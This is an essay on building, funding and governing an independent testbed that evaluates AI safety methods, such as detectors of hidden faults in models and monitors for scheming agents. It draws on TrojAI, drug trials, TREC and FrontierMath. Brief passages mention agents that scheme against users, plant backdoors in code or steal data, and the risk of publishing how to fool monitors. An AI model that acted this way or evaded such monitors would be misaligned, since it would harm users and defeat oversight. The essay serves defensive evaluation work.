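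Korevaar and colleagues require the whole confidence interval to lie beyond the pass mark, so an entrant has to do somewhat better than the mark itself. If *m* is the mark and *t* the method's true rate, the standard formula for the number of test models is

*n* = [1.645√(*m*(1 − *m*)) + 1.28√(*t*(1 − *t*))]² ÷ (*t* − *m*)²

This gives a method with true rate *t* a 90% chance of passing, and a method exactly at the mark a 5% chance. A detector that truly catches 90% of faults needs about 109 faulty models to show that it catches more than 80%. It passes if it catches at least 95 of them. If its true false-alarm rate is 2%, it also needs about 322 clean models to show a rate below 5%, and may flag no more than nine. The detector must pass both parts, and has roughly an 80% chance of doing so.

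The test therefore needs about three times as many clean models as faulty ones. TrojAI's sets were split about evenly, which suits a ranking by ROC-AUC but measures a low false-alarm rate poorly. A method that fails may still be useful. Korevaar and colleagues point out that the study may have been too small, or that the test it evaluated may be valuable in another role.

Combining the two error rates into one standard score can mislead adopters. *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* compares four imaginary cancer tests for a group in which 20% of patients have the disease. The F score, a popular average of precision and detection rate, ranks the test with the fewest false alarms highest. But that test is worse than treating every patient as positive if missing a cancer is 19 times as harmful as a false alarm.

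### Platform trials and I-SPY 2

A *platform trial* tests many treatments under one set of rules against a shared control group. It drops weak treatments early and adds new ones, so it can run for years. Ten separate trials, each with 100 patients in the treatment group and 100 in the control group, need 2,000 patients. A platform trial of the same ten treatments needs 1,100 because all ten share one control group.

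I-SPY 2 tested drugs given before surgery for early breast cancer. According to *Recent advances in neoadjuvant therapy for breast cancer*, it was a collaboration between academic researchers, the US National Cancer Institute, the Food and Drug Administration (the US drug regulator) and drug companies. Berry (2025), in *Adaptive Bayesian Clinical Trials*, reports that it ran from 2010 to 2022 and that 18 companies helped to fund it and supplied the 23 therapies it tested. Like a shared testbed, it had several sponsors and one set of rules, but many of the sponsors were testing their own therapies.

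Doctors judged a therapy by whether any invasive cancer remained in the breast and lymph nodes at surgery. Three tumour markers divided patients into eight subtypes. In each subtype, 20% of patients went to the control group, or 50% if only one experimental therapy was available. A computer program assigned the others at random, with higher odds for therapies that were doing well in that subtype, and the organisers updated the odds every month.

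In the I-SPY 2 trial, a therapy graduated once it had at least an 85% predicted chance of beating the control treatment in a later trial of 300 patients, according to *Neoadjuvant T-DM1/pertuzumab and paclitaxel/trastuzumab/pertuzumab for HER2+ breast cancer*, a report on part of the trial. It had to reach this level in only one of ten patient groups. Otherwise it left the trial when its chances became too low or it reached its maximum number of patients. The organisers kept a therapy's exit confidential until all its patients had had surgery.

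Nine of the 23 therapies in I-SPY 2 graduated, and four of the nine have since won marketing approval for some subtype of early breast cancer. Berry, who designed the trial, considers it a great success. The approvals are independent evidence that some of the drugs that graduated were good, but they can't show how many good drugs failed to graduate.

One treatment that graduated from I-SPY 2 added two drugs, veliparib and carboplatin, to standard chemotherapy. *Expanding the Use of PARP Inhibitors as Monotherapy and in Combination* reports that in one subtype it eliminated the cancer in an estimated 51% of patients, compared with 26% in the control group. In a larger trial, the cancer disappeared in 53% of patients who received both drugs and 58% of those who received carboplatin without veliparib, so veliparib had apparently added nothing. The I-SPY 2 result was right about the combination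 but could not show which drug was responsible. A team that enters three safety techniques as a package should have to submit versions with each one removed.

The shared control group matters less for detectors, because every detector can run on the same test models. It would help with methods that use up or alter what they are tested on. Human auditors can't search the same model twice, so an operator would have to assign teams to tools at random, and could compare every tool against one group of teams with only chat access. Safety training changes the model, so each method needs its own copies, but one set of untreated copies can be the control for every method.

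Dropping weak entrants early would also carry over. Suppose an operator drops any detector that has caught fewer than 20 of the first 30 faulty models. A detector with a true rate of 90% would almost never be dropped, while one with a true rate of 60% would be dropped about 70% of the time. Early graduation needs a stricter threshold than early dropping because each extra look gives a useless method another chance to pass by luck, whereas dropping methods early can't increase the number of useless ones that pass.

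There is less reason to copy the shifting odds, because they were mainly meant to give patients in the trial better treatment and they make averages harder to interpret. The drug neratinib eliminated the cancer in 37% of all patients who received it, compared with 20% of the control group. Berry calculates that the 37% would have been 27% if the program had spread neratinib evenly across the subtypes. A detector's average would be inflated in the same way if an operator ran it mostly on the models where it performed well.

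An adopter also can't use I-SPY 2's results to choose between two graduates, because the trial compared each therapy only with the control group. A testbed that runs every method on the same models can compare the methods with each other as well as with a control.

### Keeping rounds current as models change

I-SPY 2 lasted long enough for standard treatment to change. Its analysis used control patients from earlier years, but adjusted their results for trends over time and gave them less weight. *Bayesian adaptive randomization in the I-SPY2 sequential multiple assignment randomized trial* reports that current treatment eliminated the cancer in 60 to 70% of patients with some subtypes, and that researchers eventually became interested in drugs that were equally effective but less toxic. The organisers replaced I-SPY 2 with a redesigned trial in 2022.

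AI models change much faster. The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index of model capability. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that no model since has led for a third as long. The leading model changed 17 times between February 2024 and the summer of 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. At this rate, a two-year project like those in the hurricane testbed would outlast about 15 leading models.

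A testbed may not need to move that fast, because a new leading model can be only slightly better than the last, and a detector that worked on the old one might work on the new one too. But TrojAI's image detectors often failed on models from a round only a few months later, so an operator can't assume that old results still hold.

One option is to run short rounds within a long programme. Sponsors would commit money for perhaps five years, and the operator would hold a round every three or four months under stable rules. Teams could then skip a round without waiting a year for the next. However, few operators could build 109 faulty models and 322 clean ones every quarter.

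The operator can reduce that burden by keeping a fixed set of hidden reference models and adding a smaller set built from a current model. The operator can then use the reference set to compare a method from the third year with one from the first, and the new set to check whether either still works. The operator should also rerun a few old methods on every new set. If they all do worse, the new models are probably harder, but if only one does, that method is probably out of date.

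Unless a developer cooperates, the current model will usually have to be one whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best such models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of only four months. That still puts them two or three leading models behind, and a test on them can't cover a training technique that only one company uses.

Accepted methods also need retesting, which takes far fewer models than the original trial if the aim is only to detect a large drop in performance. For example, the operator could try an accepted detector on 20 new faulty models and raise a warning if it catches 15 or fewer. This would trigger a warning about 4% of the time if the detector still catches 90% of faults, and about 76% of the time if its catch rate has fallen to 70%. Over three years of quarterly retests, a detector that stays at 90% has about a 41% chance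 of at least one false warning, so a warning should lead to a larger test rather than immediate withdrawal. Detecting a smaller decline, from 90% to 80%, with similar reliability would take about 70 faulty models.

An acceptance should therefore include a date and a list of the models the method was tested on, and should lapse if nobody retests the method within, say, a year.

### Small differences in procedure

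These calculations cover only chance variation in which models are tested. Differences in how people run the test can matter just as much. In a pilot in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean AI safety institutes each tested the same open model, Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public benchmarks (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024).

One benchmark, GSM8K, consists of school mathematics problems. All three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step, and two of them used identical examples. But Singapore got 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The teams shared their code, read the transcripts together, and traced the differences to how their software extracted the final answer and to limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After debugging, Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

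The British and American teams gave their scores margins of error of about half a point. Those margins don't account for a bug or a length limit, and more test questions would not have fixed Singapore's result. A gap of 6.5 points is also most of the 10-point difference that the sample size above was calculated to detect.

The three teams deliberately used different approaches on SQuAD2.0, a reading benchmark in which some questions have no answer. The American institute spent extra time on detailed instructions and had the model reason step by step, while the others gave basic instructions. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in the Singaporean and 73.3 in the British. All three scores are valid, but the American one measures what the model can do with careful preparation, and the other two measure what it does with little.

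The pilot tested a model rather than a safety method, and the institutes chose easy benchmarks because they mainly wanted to learn how to work together. Safety methods probably allow more such differences, because an auditing tool's results depend on the agent that uses it, the agent's instructions, the length of the investigation and the judge that marks the answer. The network, now called the International Network of Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, followed the pilot with a joint exercise on AI agents, described in its *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025).

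After the pilot, the institutes discussed registering experiments in advance and agreeing on how to report negative results. A testbed operator should register its settings before each round, including length limits and the code that extracts answers, and keep them the same for every entrant. Before announcing results, the operator could have a second institution rerun a few methods from the written instructions. A similar comparison in the pilot exposed a fault that Singapore's team could easily have missed on its own.

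## Paying for a testbed over several years

A testbed needs steady funding for fresh test models, quarterly rounds and repeat runs at a second institution. If it closes after two rounds, it can't retest the methods it has accepted, and its staff will start looking for other jobs well before the closing date.

### What an operator has to pay for

Staff will probably cost the most, because people who can hide a fault in a model or break a defence can also work for an AI company. Beth Barnes, who founded the evaluation non-profit METR, writes in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR has to compete with the leading AI companies directly for talent. A large budget doesn't fully solve this. Barnes has also said that METR was struggling to hire enough researchers despite the money it had raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*

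The operator also pays for building and checking the test models and for the computers that run entrants' software. Grants to entrants are optional, but some university teams may be unable to take part without one.

The cost of security is easy to underestimate. METR (2026) reports that someone stole an API key, a credential that lets software use a paid service. METR and an outside consultant found no damage beyond the key, but METR tightened its rules for staff, expanded its monitoring and added spending alerts. Then, in early May 2026, hackers began a sustained campaign against METR and probed for internal data. A testbed would hold hidden test models and unreleased safety methods, so its operators should expect similar attacks.

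The last item is reporting. The operator has to write up each round, release the models it retires, and pay a second institution to rerun a few methods.

### An illustrative annual budget

The budget below is an illustration, and every price in it is an assumption. It covers a testbed for detectors of hidden behaviour, with four rounds and 40 submissions a year.

The operator replaces its main set of test models once a year. This set contains the 109 faulty and 322 clean models that the earlier pass mark required. About 170 newer models, spread over the four rounds, bring the total to about 600. TrojAI's testers built roughly 2.5 models for every one they used, so if each attempt costs $1,000, each model used costs about $2,500.

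| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 14 people at $300,000 each, including benefits and office costs | $4.20 million |
| Test models | 600 usable models at $2,500 each | $1.50 million |
| Running entrants' software | 40 submissions, each on 475 models at $25 per model | $0.48 million |
| Grants to entrants | Ten grants of $100,000, about the average in the hurricane testbed | $1.00 million |
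| Security | Outside tests, monitoring and isolated servers | $0.60 million |
| Reporting | Publications, a yearly meeting and repeat runs elsewhere | $0.40 million |
| Reserve | 10% of the items above | $0.82 million |
| **Total** | | **$9.00 million** |

Of the 14 staff, five build and check test models, three run the submissions, two handle the statistics, two attack the methods and two manage the organisation.

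The total depends most on salaries and on how much computing each method uses. If each person costs $500,000, the total rises to about $12 million. If the operator repeats every run 16 times, as *AuditBench* did with its auditing agent, it rises to almost $17 million. An operator should therefore set a computing limit for each submission and charge entrants who want to exceed it.

A smaller testbed with half the staff, half the test models and no grants would cost about $4.5 million a year, but its results would be less precise. Halving the number of models again would save little, because most of the remaining cost is staff and security.

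### Whether the spending pays off

The best evidence on returns comes from the Text REtrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly contest for search software that NIST started in 1992. NIST supplies a large collection of documents and a list of search questions. Entrants run their own software, and judges decide which of the documents it finds are relevant. NIST hired the research institute RTI International to assess the contest's value. Rowe, Wood and colleagues (2010), in *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST’s Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program*, estimated that each dollar spent on the contest had produced between $3.35 and $5.07 in benefits.

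They compared the real world with one in which TREC had never existed, and estimated the value of the difference using *contingent valuation*, which means asking people directly how much something is worth to them. They received answers from 404 researchers and based the estimate on the 93 in the United States. Of these, 28 worked at companies that accounted for 58% of American firms' research spending on search in 2008, and 61 worked at universities that accounted for 47% of academic spending.

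| 1991–2009, in 2009 dollars | Respondents' organisations only | Scaled up to the whole US field |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits | $105 million | $153 million |
| Costs to sponsors and users | $30 million | $30 million |
| Benefits per dollar, after discounting at 7% a year | $3.35 | $5.07 |

The method relies on researchers' guesses about a world without TREC, which nobody can check. Ninety-one of the 93 respondents had used TREC's test collections, and people who found the contest valuable were probably more willing to answer a survey about it. On the other hand, the totals leave out foreign researchers and the public, who also gained from better search engines.

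Rowe and colleagues estimated that, without TREC, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching the web between 1999 and 2009. This estimate deserves little weight because it depends on the respondents' average guess that TREC had enabled 32% of the improvement in web search.

Some harder evidence that search software improved comes from Buckley, Singhal and Mitra (1997), whom Rowe and colleagues cite. They ran several years' versions of the competing systems on the original 1992 test collection and found that most had improved significantly. Their own system improved by 20 to 25% a year on average. Some of this improvement would presumably have happened without a contest.

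TREC seems to have been worth its cost, since the benefits would exceed the costs even if the respondents had overstated the benefits threefold. But an AI testbed might not bring the same return. Much of TREC's value came from test collections that anyone could reuse. Seventy of the 93 respondents had published papers based on them, and 44 had used them for tasks that TREC did not study. If a testbed's models are kept hidden, other researchers can't reuse them until they are retired.

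At about $1.5 million a year, TREC was also much cheaper than the illustrative testbed. It did not have to run entrants' software or build anything like a faulty model. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, praised TREC for reviving search research, but told Rowe and colleagues that it had mattered less to web search since the early 2000s, when its collections did not keep up in size with those of search companies. Sponsors of an AI testbed should expect to spend more on test models as commercial models grow.

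### How long each kind of money lasts

Rowe and colleagues explain that companies would not have paid for TREC on their own because a firm that builds a shared test collection bears the whole cost, while most of the benefit goes to other firms. The same is true of a testbed for safety methods, so its sponsors will mostly be governments, donors or groups of companies. These sponsors differ in how long they commit for and how easily they can leave.

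| Source | How long the money usually lasts | How a payer withdraws |
|---|---|---|
| Government programme | Several years, sometimes decades | Lets a grant end or cuts the budget |
| Member dues | One year at a time | Resigns |
| Pooled grant fund | Until the fund has spent it | Declines to add more |
| Philanthropy | One grant, often for a few years | Declines to renew |
| Entry fees | One round | Does not enter |
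| Levy on developers | As long as the law or agreement lasts | Lobbies for repeal, or leaves if the levy is voluntary |

Government money has the best record of lasting. From 1998 to 2009, TREC's sponsors spent between $1.5 million and $2.2 million on it every year. But a long-running grant can still end abruptly. CASP is a contest, held every two years, in which teams predict protein shapes before the experimental results are public. The US National Institutes of Health grant record *Center for Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP)* lists a $638,990 award for fiscal year 2024. The grant began in June 2012 and its term ended on 31 May 2025, about a year before the next contest was due.

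CASP's grant was less than a tenth of the illustrative budget, so a low budget does not protect a contest from a funding gap. CASP could fairly easily have built up a reserve of one year's costs over 13 years, though public funders often do not let grantees save grant money. Wealthy companies enter CASP, including Google DeepMind, whose AlphaFold program came first in 2018 and 2020. A company like that could easily cover a gap, but the organisers would then depend on a team that they score. An operator should look for its next sponsor at least two years before a major grant ends, while it can still afford to turn down an entrant's offer.

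### Two pooled funds for AI safety

In October 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up the AI Safety Fund through their industry association, the Frontier Model Forum. Three foundations and the investor Jaan Tallinn also contributed. According to the Forum's *AI Safety Fund*, the fund raised a little over $10 million, which would pay for the illustrative testbed for just over a year.

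At first a separate non-profit, the Meridian Institute, administered the fund. In *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund*, the Frontier Model Forum also promised an advisory committee of independent experts. But in June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, which is the companies' own association, began to manage the fund itself. The fund lost the administrator that had kept the companies at a distance, without any sponsor having to withdraw.

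The fund made further grants in December 2025, giving more than $5 million to 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals, according to Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. With one of the grants, Apollo Research is building monitors for AI agents that scheme against their users, and a testbed could test these monitors. The fund had called for proposals in late 2024, so applicants waited about a year. The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow, urgent projects and has not announced any plan to refill the fund.

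The Alignment Project is larger. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) launched it in July 2025 as a £15 million fund for research on making AI systems behave as people intend. By February 2026 it had £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Its other backers include Microsoft, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, and government bodies in Canada and Australia. AISI received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

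Such a fund could pay for a testbed for nearly four years on the illustrative budget, since £27 million is about $35 million at $1.30 to the pound. The Alignment Project instead divided the money among 60 projects, an average of £450,000 each.

Some of a pooled fund's support is more useful to an operator than the rest. At the launch, CIFAR (2025), the Canadian research institute that channels Canada's share, said its contribution of up to $1 million was specifically for Canadian research. Amazon offered up to £5 million in cloud computing credits, more than three times what the illustrative testbed would spend in a year on test models and entrants' runs. But credits can't pay the staff, who account for about half the budget.

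The British government also said in February that a second round would open in the summer of 2026. By August, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* said that applications were closed and that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although AISI expected to offer other academic grants. Researchers who already had grants lost nothing, but a testbed that went a year without funding would have to lay off people it had struggled to hire and would miss several generations of models.

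### Donations, dues and fees

METR's fundraising shows that philanthropy can provide large sums quickly. In August 2026, METR announced that donors had committed about $71 million over the previous six months, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. The $71 million would pay for the illustrative testbed for almost eight years.

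The increase may be smaller than it looks. The $71 million consists of commitments, which donors often pay over several years. If they spread it over five, METR will receive about $14 million a year, roughly what it received in 2024. Such figures are hard to compare. In October 2024, for example, the Audacious Project, in which several large donors fund ideas together, committed about $38 million to a joint project by METR and the research organisation RAND. METR's share was about $17 million, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). This is more than METR's reported contributions for all of that year, so at least some of the money must belong to other years.

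METR gives up some income to stay independent. According to its *Featured Research*, it takes no payment for its risk assessments. METR also states on its fundraising page that it can't accept donations made or directed by employees of leading AI companies, which rules out many people who have both money and an interest in AI safety. METR does accept free access to the companies' models, and a company could withdraw that access much faster than a foundation could cancel a grant. A testbed that relies on free model access should find out what that access would cost.

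Donors can lose interest in a topic, and some gifts are restricted to a specific purpose. Epoch AI's *Funders* lists gifts from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, including $8.5 million in April 2025 and $22.7 million for general support in October 2026. It also lists $2.74 million for a tracker of data centres and $600,000 for computing. A testbed operator needs mostly general support, because few donors will want to give specifically for a security audit or a third year of retesting.

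Member dues would spread the cost among the organisations that use the results. Six developers paying $1.5 million each would cover the illustrative budget. But a member could resign if its method scored badly or its profits fell. A minimum term of three years and a year's notice would give the operator time to find a replacement.

Entry fees can't fund a testbed of this kind. To cover $9 million from 40 submissions, the operator would have to charge $225,000 each, which would exclude nearly every university. A fee of $5,000 would discourage frivolous entries but bring in only about 2% of the budget. Drug companies helped pay for I-SPY 2 because a good result could lead to an approved product, but most inventors of safety methods can expect no comparable reward.

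### A share of developers' spending

The proposal closest to a levy is Koivula and Tlaie's *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Tech Policy Press, July 2025). AI companies would pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors who examine the companies' models. Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Capital spending at the top companies then ranged from $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would owe roughly $10 million to $50 million, which Koivula and Tlaie say is similar to what large American companies pay for financial audits.

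Koivula and Tlaie model their AI fund on the German inspection association TÜV. After a steam boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865, more than 20 business owners founded an association to inspect and insure boilers. The AI fund would likewise act before governments forced it to. An independent non-profit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. The Frontier Model Forum could provide the first money by expanding the AI Safety Fund. They would also rotate assessors, as Britain does with auditors of listed companies, so that none came to depend on a single developer.

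One company contributing at the bottom of the range could pay for the illustrative testbed by itself. But the proposal is ambitious, because each company would contribute about as much as the AI Safety Fund has raised from all its backers since 2023. Nothing in the fund's history suggests that the companies would pay this much voluntarily.

Capital spending is also an awkward basis for the charge. A developer that rents its computers from a cloud company records much of the cost as an operating expense, so the cloud company would owe more and the developer less. If spending fell by half, so would the fund's income, while the assessors' salaries stayed the same. A charge based on the computing a developer uses, averaged over three years, would largely avoid both problems.

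The AI Safety Fund also shows a risk in the proposed management. Koivula and Tlaie cite Meridian's role in that fund as a precedent for independent administration, but Meridian had announced its closure the month before they published. Independent administration is still a sound idea, but the fund's founding agreement should name a second independent administrator to take over if the first closes.

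CNBC reports that in September 2026 the AI developer Anthropic said money for independent evaluation should in the long term come from pooled or government sources. For now, it is paying Accenture directly because it considers the work urgent and no settled funding system exists. The statement is welcome, but it does not commit Anthropic to contribute to a pool.

A law could stop companies leaving by making contributions compulsory. American legislators have so far concentrated on who should assess AI companies. CNBC reports that California has passed a framework for independent verification organisations and created a registry of AI auditors, and that a bill in Congress would also include such organisations. A levy would be a separate decision, and developers would have more reason to resist it.

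Koivula and Tlaie designed their fund to pay for assessments of models, with no testbed in mind. But the fund would have to keep a list of approved evaluation methods and would need evidence about which methods work, so a testbed would be a natural use of some of the money. If six companies contributed $10 million each, the illustrative testbed would take 15% of the total.

Until such a fund exists, an operator will probably have to combine money from several sponsors. It could ask each for a five-year commitment, with payment a year in advance, and arrange for the commitments to end in different years. With five equal sponsors, each would pay $1.8 million a year. If one left after two years, the operator would have about $1.6 million in reserve, enough to cover most of the lost contribution for a year while it looked for a new sponsor.

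## Keeping sponsors from shaping the results

A testbed with five sponsors can survive losing one, but any of them may still try to influence its results. An AI developer that sponsors the testbed might want its own monitor to do well, or might prefer that nobody test for a fault its models have. The best evidence on how much sponsors affect results comes from medicine, where companies pay for many of the trials of their own products.

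### Industry money and drug trials

In 2017, Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, published *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review by Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues. It draws on 75 papers, each of which compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. Together, the papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

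The review gives its results as *risk ratios*, which are the share of industry-sponsored studies with some feature divided by the share of other studies with it. If 60 of every 100 other studies found that a product worked well, a ratio of 1.27 means that about 76 of every 100 industry-sponsored studies did.

| Feature of the study | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
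| Favourable results on whether the product works | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Favourable overall conclusions | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Favourable results on harms | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Satisfactory blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

The reviewers rate the quality of the evidence as moderate for the first row, low for the second and very low for the third, where the interval is too wide to support a conclusion.

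Industry-sponsored studies did no worse than other studies on the usual quality checks. They were similar in how they randomised patients, followed them up and selected outcomes to report, and more of them had satisfactory blinding, meaning that the people involved did not know who was getting which treatment. The bias therefore seems to come from something these checks don't cover. Medical Xpress (2017) lists other ways a sponsor can influence a study, including the framing of the question, the analysis of the data and "spin" in the conclusions. For example, a company might compare its drug with a weak rival in an otherwise flawless trial.

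Some of the favourable results could also have an innocent explanation, since companies may mostly pay for trials of products they already have good reason to think will work. But that could not explain the last row of the table, where the conclusions of industry-sponsored studies matched their results less often.

Mixed funding may reduce a sponsor's influence a little. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92% of the 303 trials funded by industry alone, and in 80% of the 106 that also had other funders. The gap was similar between trials with an industry employee among the authors (91%) and those without one (79%). Funding and authorship were not assigned at random, and highly cited trials are more likely to be successes anyway. Still, 80% is high, so adding a second funder does not make a study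 neutral.

An AI testbed could have the same problem without any cheating. Suppose a sponsor's monitor catches 95% of an AI agent's attempts to plant backdoors in code but only 60% of its attempts to steal data, and a rival's monitor catches 80% of both. If 80% of the test cases involve backdoors, the sponsor's monitor wins 88% to 80%. If the cases are evenly split, it loses 77.5% to 80%. Running the test blind on sequestered data would not help, because the mix of cases would still determine which monitor wins.

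### How the Health Effects Institute divides control

The Health Effects Institute (HEI) in Boston, which studies how air pollution affects people's health, has dealt with this problem since the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry jointly founded it in 1980. The EPA limits pollution from vehicles, and the industry has to meet those limits. Each had distrusted research that the other paid for.

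EPA and industry usually contribute about equally to the Health Effects Institute's core budget. EPA's *Partnership with the Health Effects Institute* (2019) puts the agency's grant for 2015 to 2020 at $25 million, so with equal money from industry the institute had roughly $10 million a year. Many companies share industry's half. In the mid-1980s there were 24, so the average manufacturer provided about 2% of the core budget, too little for a threat to leave to give it much influence.

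The EPA's administrator and the main industry sponsors have to agree on who sits on the Health Effects Institute's board, but the directors do not work for either side. According to a presentation by the institute, the board appoints two committees without consulting the sponsors. The Research Committee selects studies through open competition. The Review Committee, which has different members, examines the results and writes a commentary on each study.

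People who have chosen a study and followed it for years want it to succeed, so it matters that others evaluate the results. In the hurricane testbed, the forecasters who advised research teams also helped evaluate those teams' methods. An AI testbed could have one committee to choose the faults and approve the test design, and another to review the results before publication.

HEI publishes all results, positive or negative, with the commentary, so a sponsor can't suppress a study it dislikes. The institute's charter, as EPA quotes it, is to conduct and evaluate research and provide the results to the public and government agencies. A testbed operator could likewise publish each method's error rates and leave adopters to decide what to use.

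### The Six Cities reanalysis

HEI's best-known test came from a dispute over tiny airborne particles. The Harvard Six Cities Study had followed about 8,000 American adults for 14 to 16 years. In 1993 its researchers reported that the death rate was 26% higher in the most polluted city than in the cleanest, after adjusting for smoking and other differences. This study and a larger one by the American Cancer Society were the scientific basis for the air standards that the EPA set in 1997. Industry groups and lawmakers questioned whether the studies were reliable, but the researchers could not simply release the raw data because it contained private information about the participants.

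HEI chose a new team, led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa, and arranged its confidential access to the data. The team checked the data against the original records, repeated the original calculations, and then tried many other analyses. It calculated the difference between the dirtiest and cleanest cities as 28%. Its report, published in 2000, confirmed the main findings of both studies. The Health Effects Institute's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) still lists this reanalysis among the institute's most important work.

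The result went against the motor industry, which was paying half of HEI's core budget. That is some evidence of independence, although the EPA paid the other half and the result supported its standards. It is more reassuring that HEI also published a finding that complicated the EPA's case. In the cancer society's data, the team found that sulphur dioxide was also associated with deaths, and that adjusting for it weakened the association between deaths and fine particles.

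HEI's own account celebrates its successes, so it can't show which studies its committees turned down or never considered. But its recent results do not consistently favour one sponsor. One study in the 2025 annual report found that national limits on exhaust fumes had probably reduced harm to newborns, while local schemes to ease traffic had made little difference.

An AI testbed will face similar disputes when a developer says the operator scored its method unfairly. The operator can't give the developer the hidden test models, because the developer could then prepare for them. But the operator could give them in confidence to a third team, along with the developer's software and the logs, and publish what that team finds.

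### OpenAI and the FrontierMath problems

A well-known failure of this kind in AI research involved FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the capability index, introduced it in November 2024, when the leading models could solve fewer than 2% of the problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its new o3 model had scored about 25%. At about the same time, Epoch AI added an acknowledgement of OpenAI's support to its paper on the benchmark.

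In January 2025 a user of the forum LessWrong drew attention to this and said that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about OpenAI's role. Tamay Besiroglu, then Epoch AI's associate director, replied that Epoch AI's contract had barred it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. He said Epoch AI should have pushed harder to be open with the mathematicians. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions, and its agreement not to train its models on them was only verbal. Epoch AI planned to check the company's claims with a holdout set, but the set was not yet ready, so Epoch AI could not vouch for the 25% score.

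In April 2025 Epoch AI tested the version of o3 that OpenAI had released, and it scored about 10%. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI's higher score might have come from more computing power, better supporting software or a different selection of problems. These explanations are plausible, and nobody has shown that OpenAI trained on the problems. But readers in December had only the sponsor's word for the higher score.

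Epoch AI responded that OpenAI had commissioned and owned 300 problems but would not get the solutions to a set of 50. When a harder set of problems followed later in 2025, Epoch AI withheld 20 of them from OpenAI entirely. In January 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro had solved ten of those 20 and only five of the 28 that OpenAI could see. If OpenAI had trained on the problems it could see, the model should have done better on those.

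FrontierMath's holdout problems were an improvement because they let outsiders check for cheating, but a sponsor still owned much of the test. The same arrangement would be worse in a testbed for safety methods than in a test of models' abilities like FrontierMath, because a sponsor could tune its detector to the faults it would be scored on. The operator should own the test material from the start and tell everyone who helps build it who is paying for it.

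### A rule for each point of influence

The table sets out how a sponsor could steer a testbed and a rule against each attempt.

| What a sponsor could steer | How it might do so | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of faults | Leave out a fault that its own models have | Anyone may propose faults, and a committee without sponsor employees chooses |
| Entrants | Keep out a rival | The same published entry requirements apply to everyone, and no sponsor has a veto |
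| Metrics | Push for a measure that suits its method | The operator registers metrics before submissions open |
| Early sight | Study the hidden models, or prepare a response before others see the results | No sponsor sees sequestered data, and sponsors get the results when the public does |
| Publication | Delay or soften a bad result | The operator publishes every scored result by a fixed date, and sponsors have no right of approval |
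| Renewal of funds | Threaten to leave after a bad result | Sponsors decide on renewal before they see the round's results |

The choice of faults needs the most care because the standard checks don't cover it, just as they don't cover the choice of question in a drug trial. Developers that sponsor the testbed should still be able to propose faults, since they know more than anyone about how their models fail. But the operator should publish every proposal, with the committee's reasons for accepting or rejecting it, once the round is over. Publishing them earlier would tell entrants what to look for.

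Metrics sometimes have to change. TrojAI's testers, for instance, had good reason to replace cross-entropy with ROC-AUC. An operator can announce that such a change will take effect in the next round and report both metrics for a while, so readers can see whether the change helped anyone in particular.

Entrants should be able to see their own results before publication, because an operator can make mistakes that only the entrant would notice. Brundage and colleagues recommend that companies under audit have a structured chance to correct factual errors without unduly influencing the conclusions. A testbed could give each entrant its results ten working days before publication and print any written objections beside them. A sponsor that entered a method would get the same ten days as other entrants and would not see its rivals' results.

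Publication needs an exception for security, because a report that explained exactly how to fool a widely used monitor could help attackers. The operator might withhold those details for 90 days while the developer fixes the problem, but should still publish the score on time. The operator should also list entrants that withdraw after a scored run, so that a sponsor can't hide a failure by withdrawing.

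Two 2026 papers on who should check AI companies offer a way to test these rules, although both have authors who work for organisations that evaluate or audit AI and could gain from more of this work. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, and companies to accept standard terms so that they can't shop around for a lenient auditor. They also want waiting periods for people who move between auditing and industry. The table has no rule about staff and should have one, because an engineer who hopes to work for a sponsor next year may hesitate to give its detector a failing result. But a long ban on joining AI companies would make it even harder for a testbed to hire. A less restrictive rule would require staff to report any job discussions with a company and stop handling its entries, and would bar new staff from working on their former employer's methods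 for a year.

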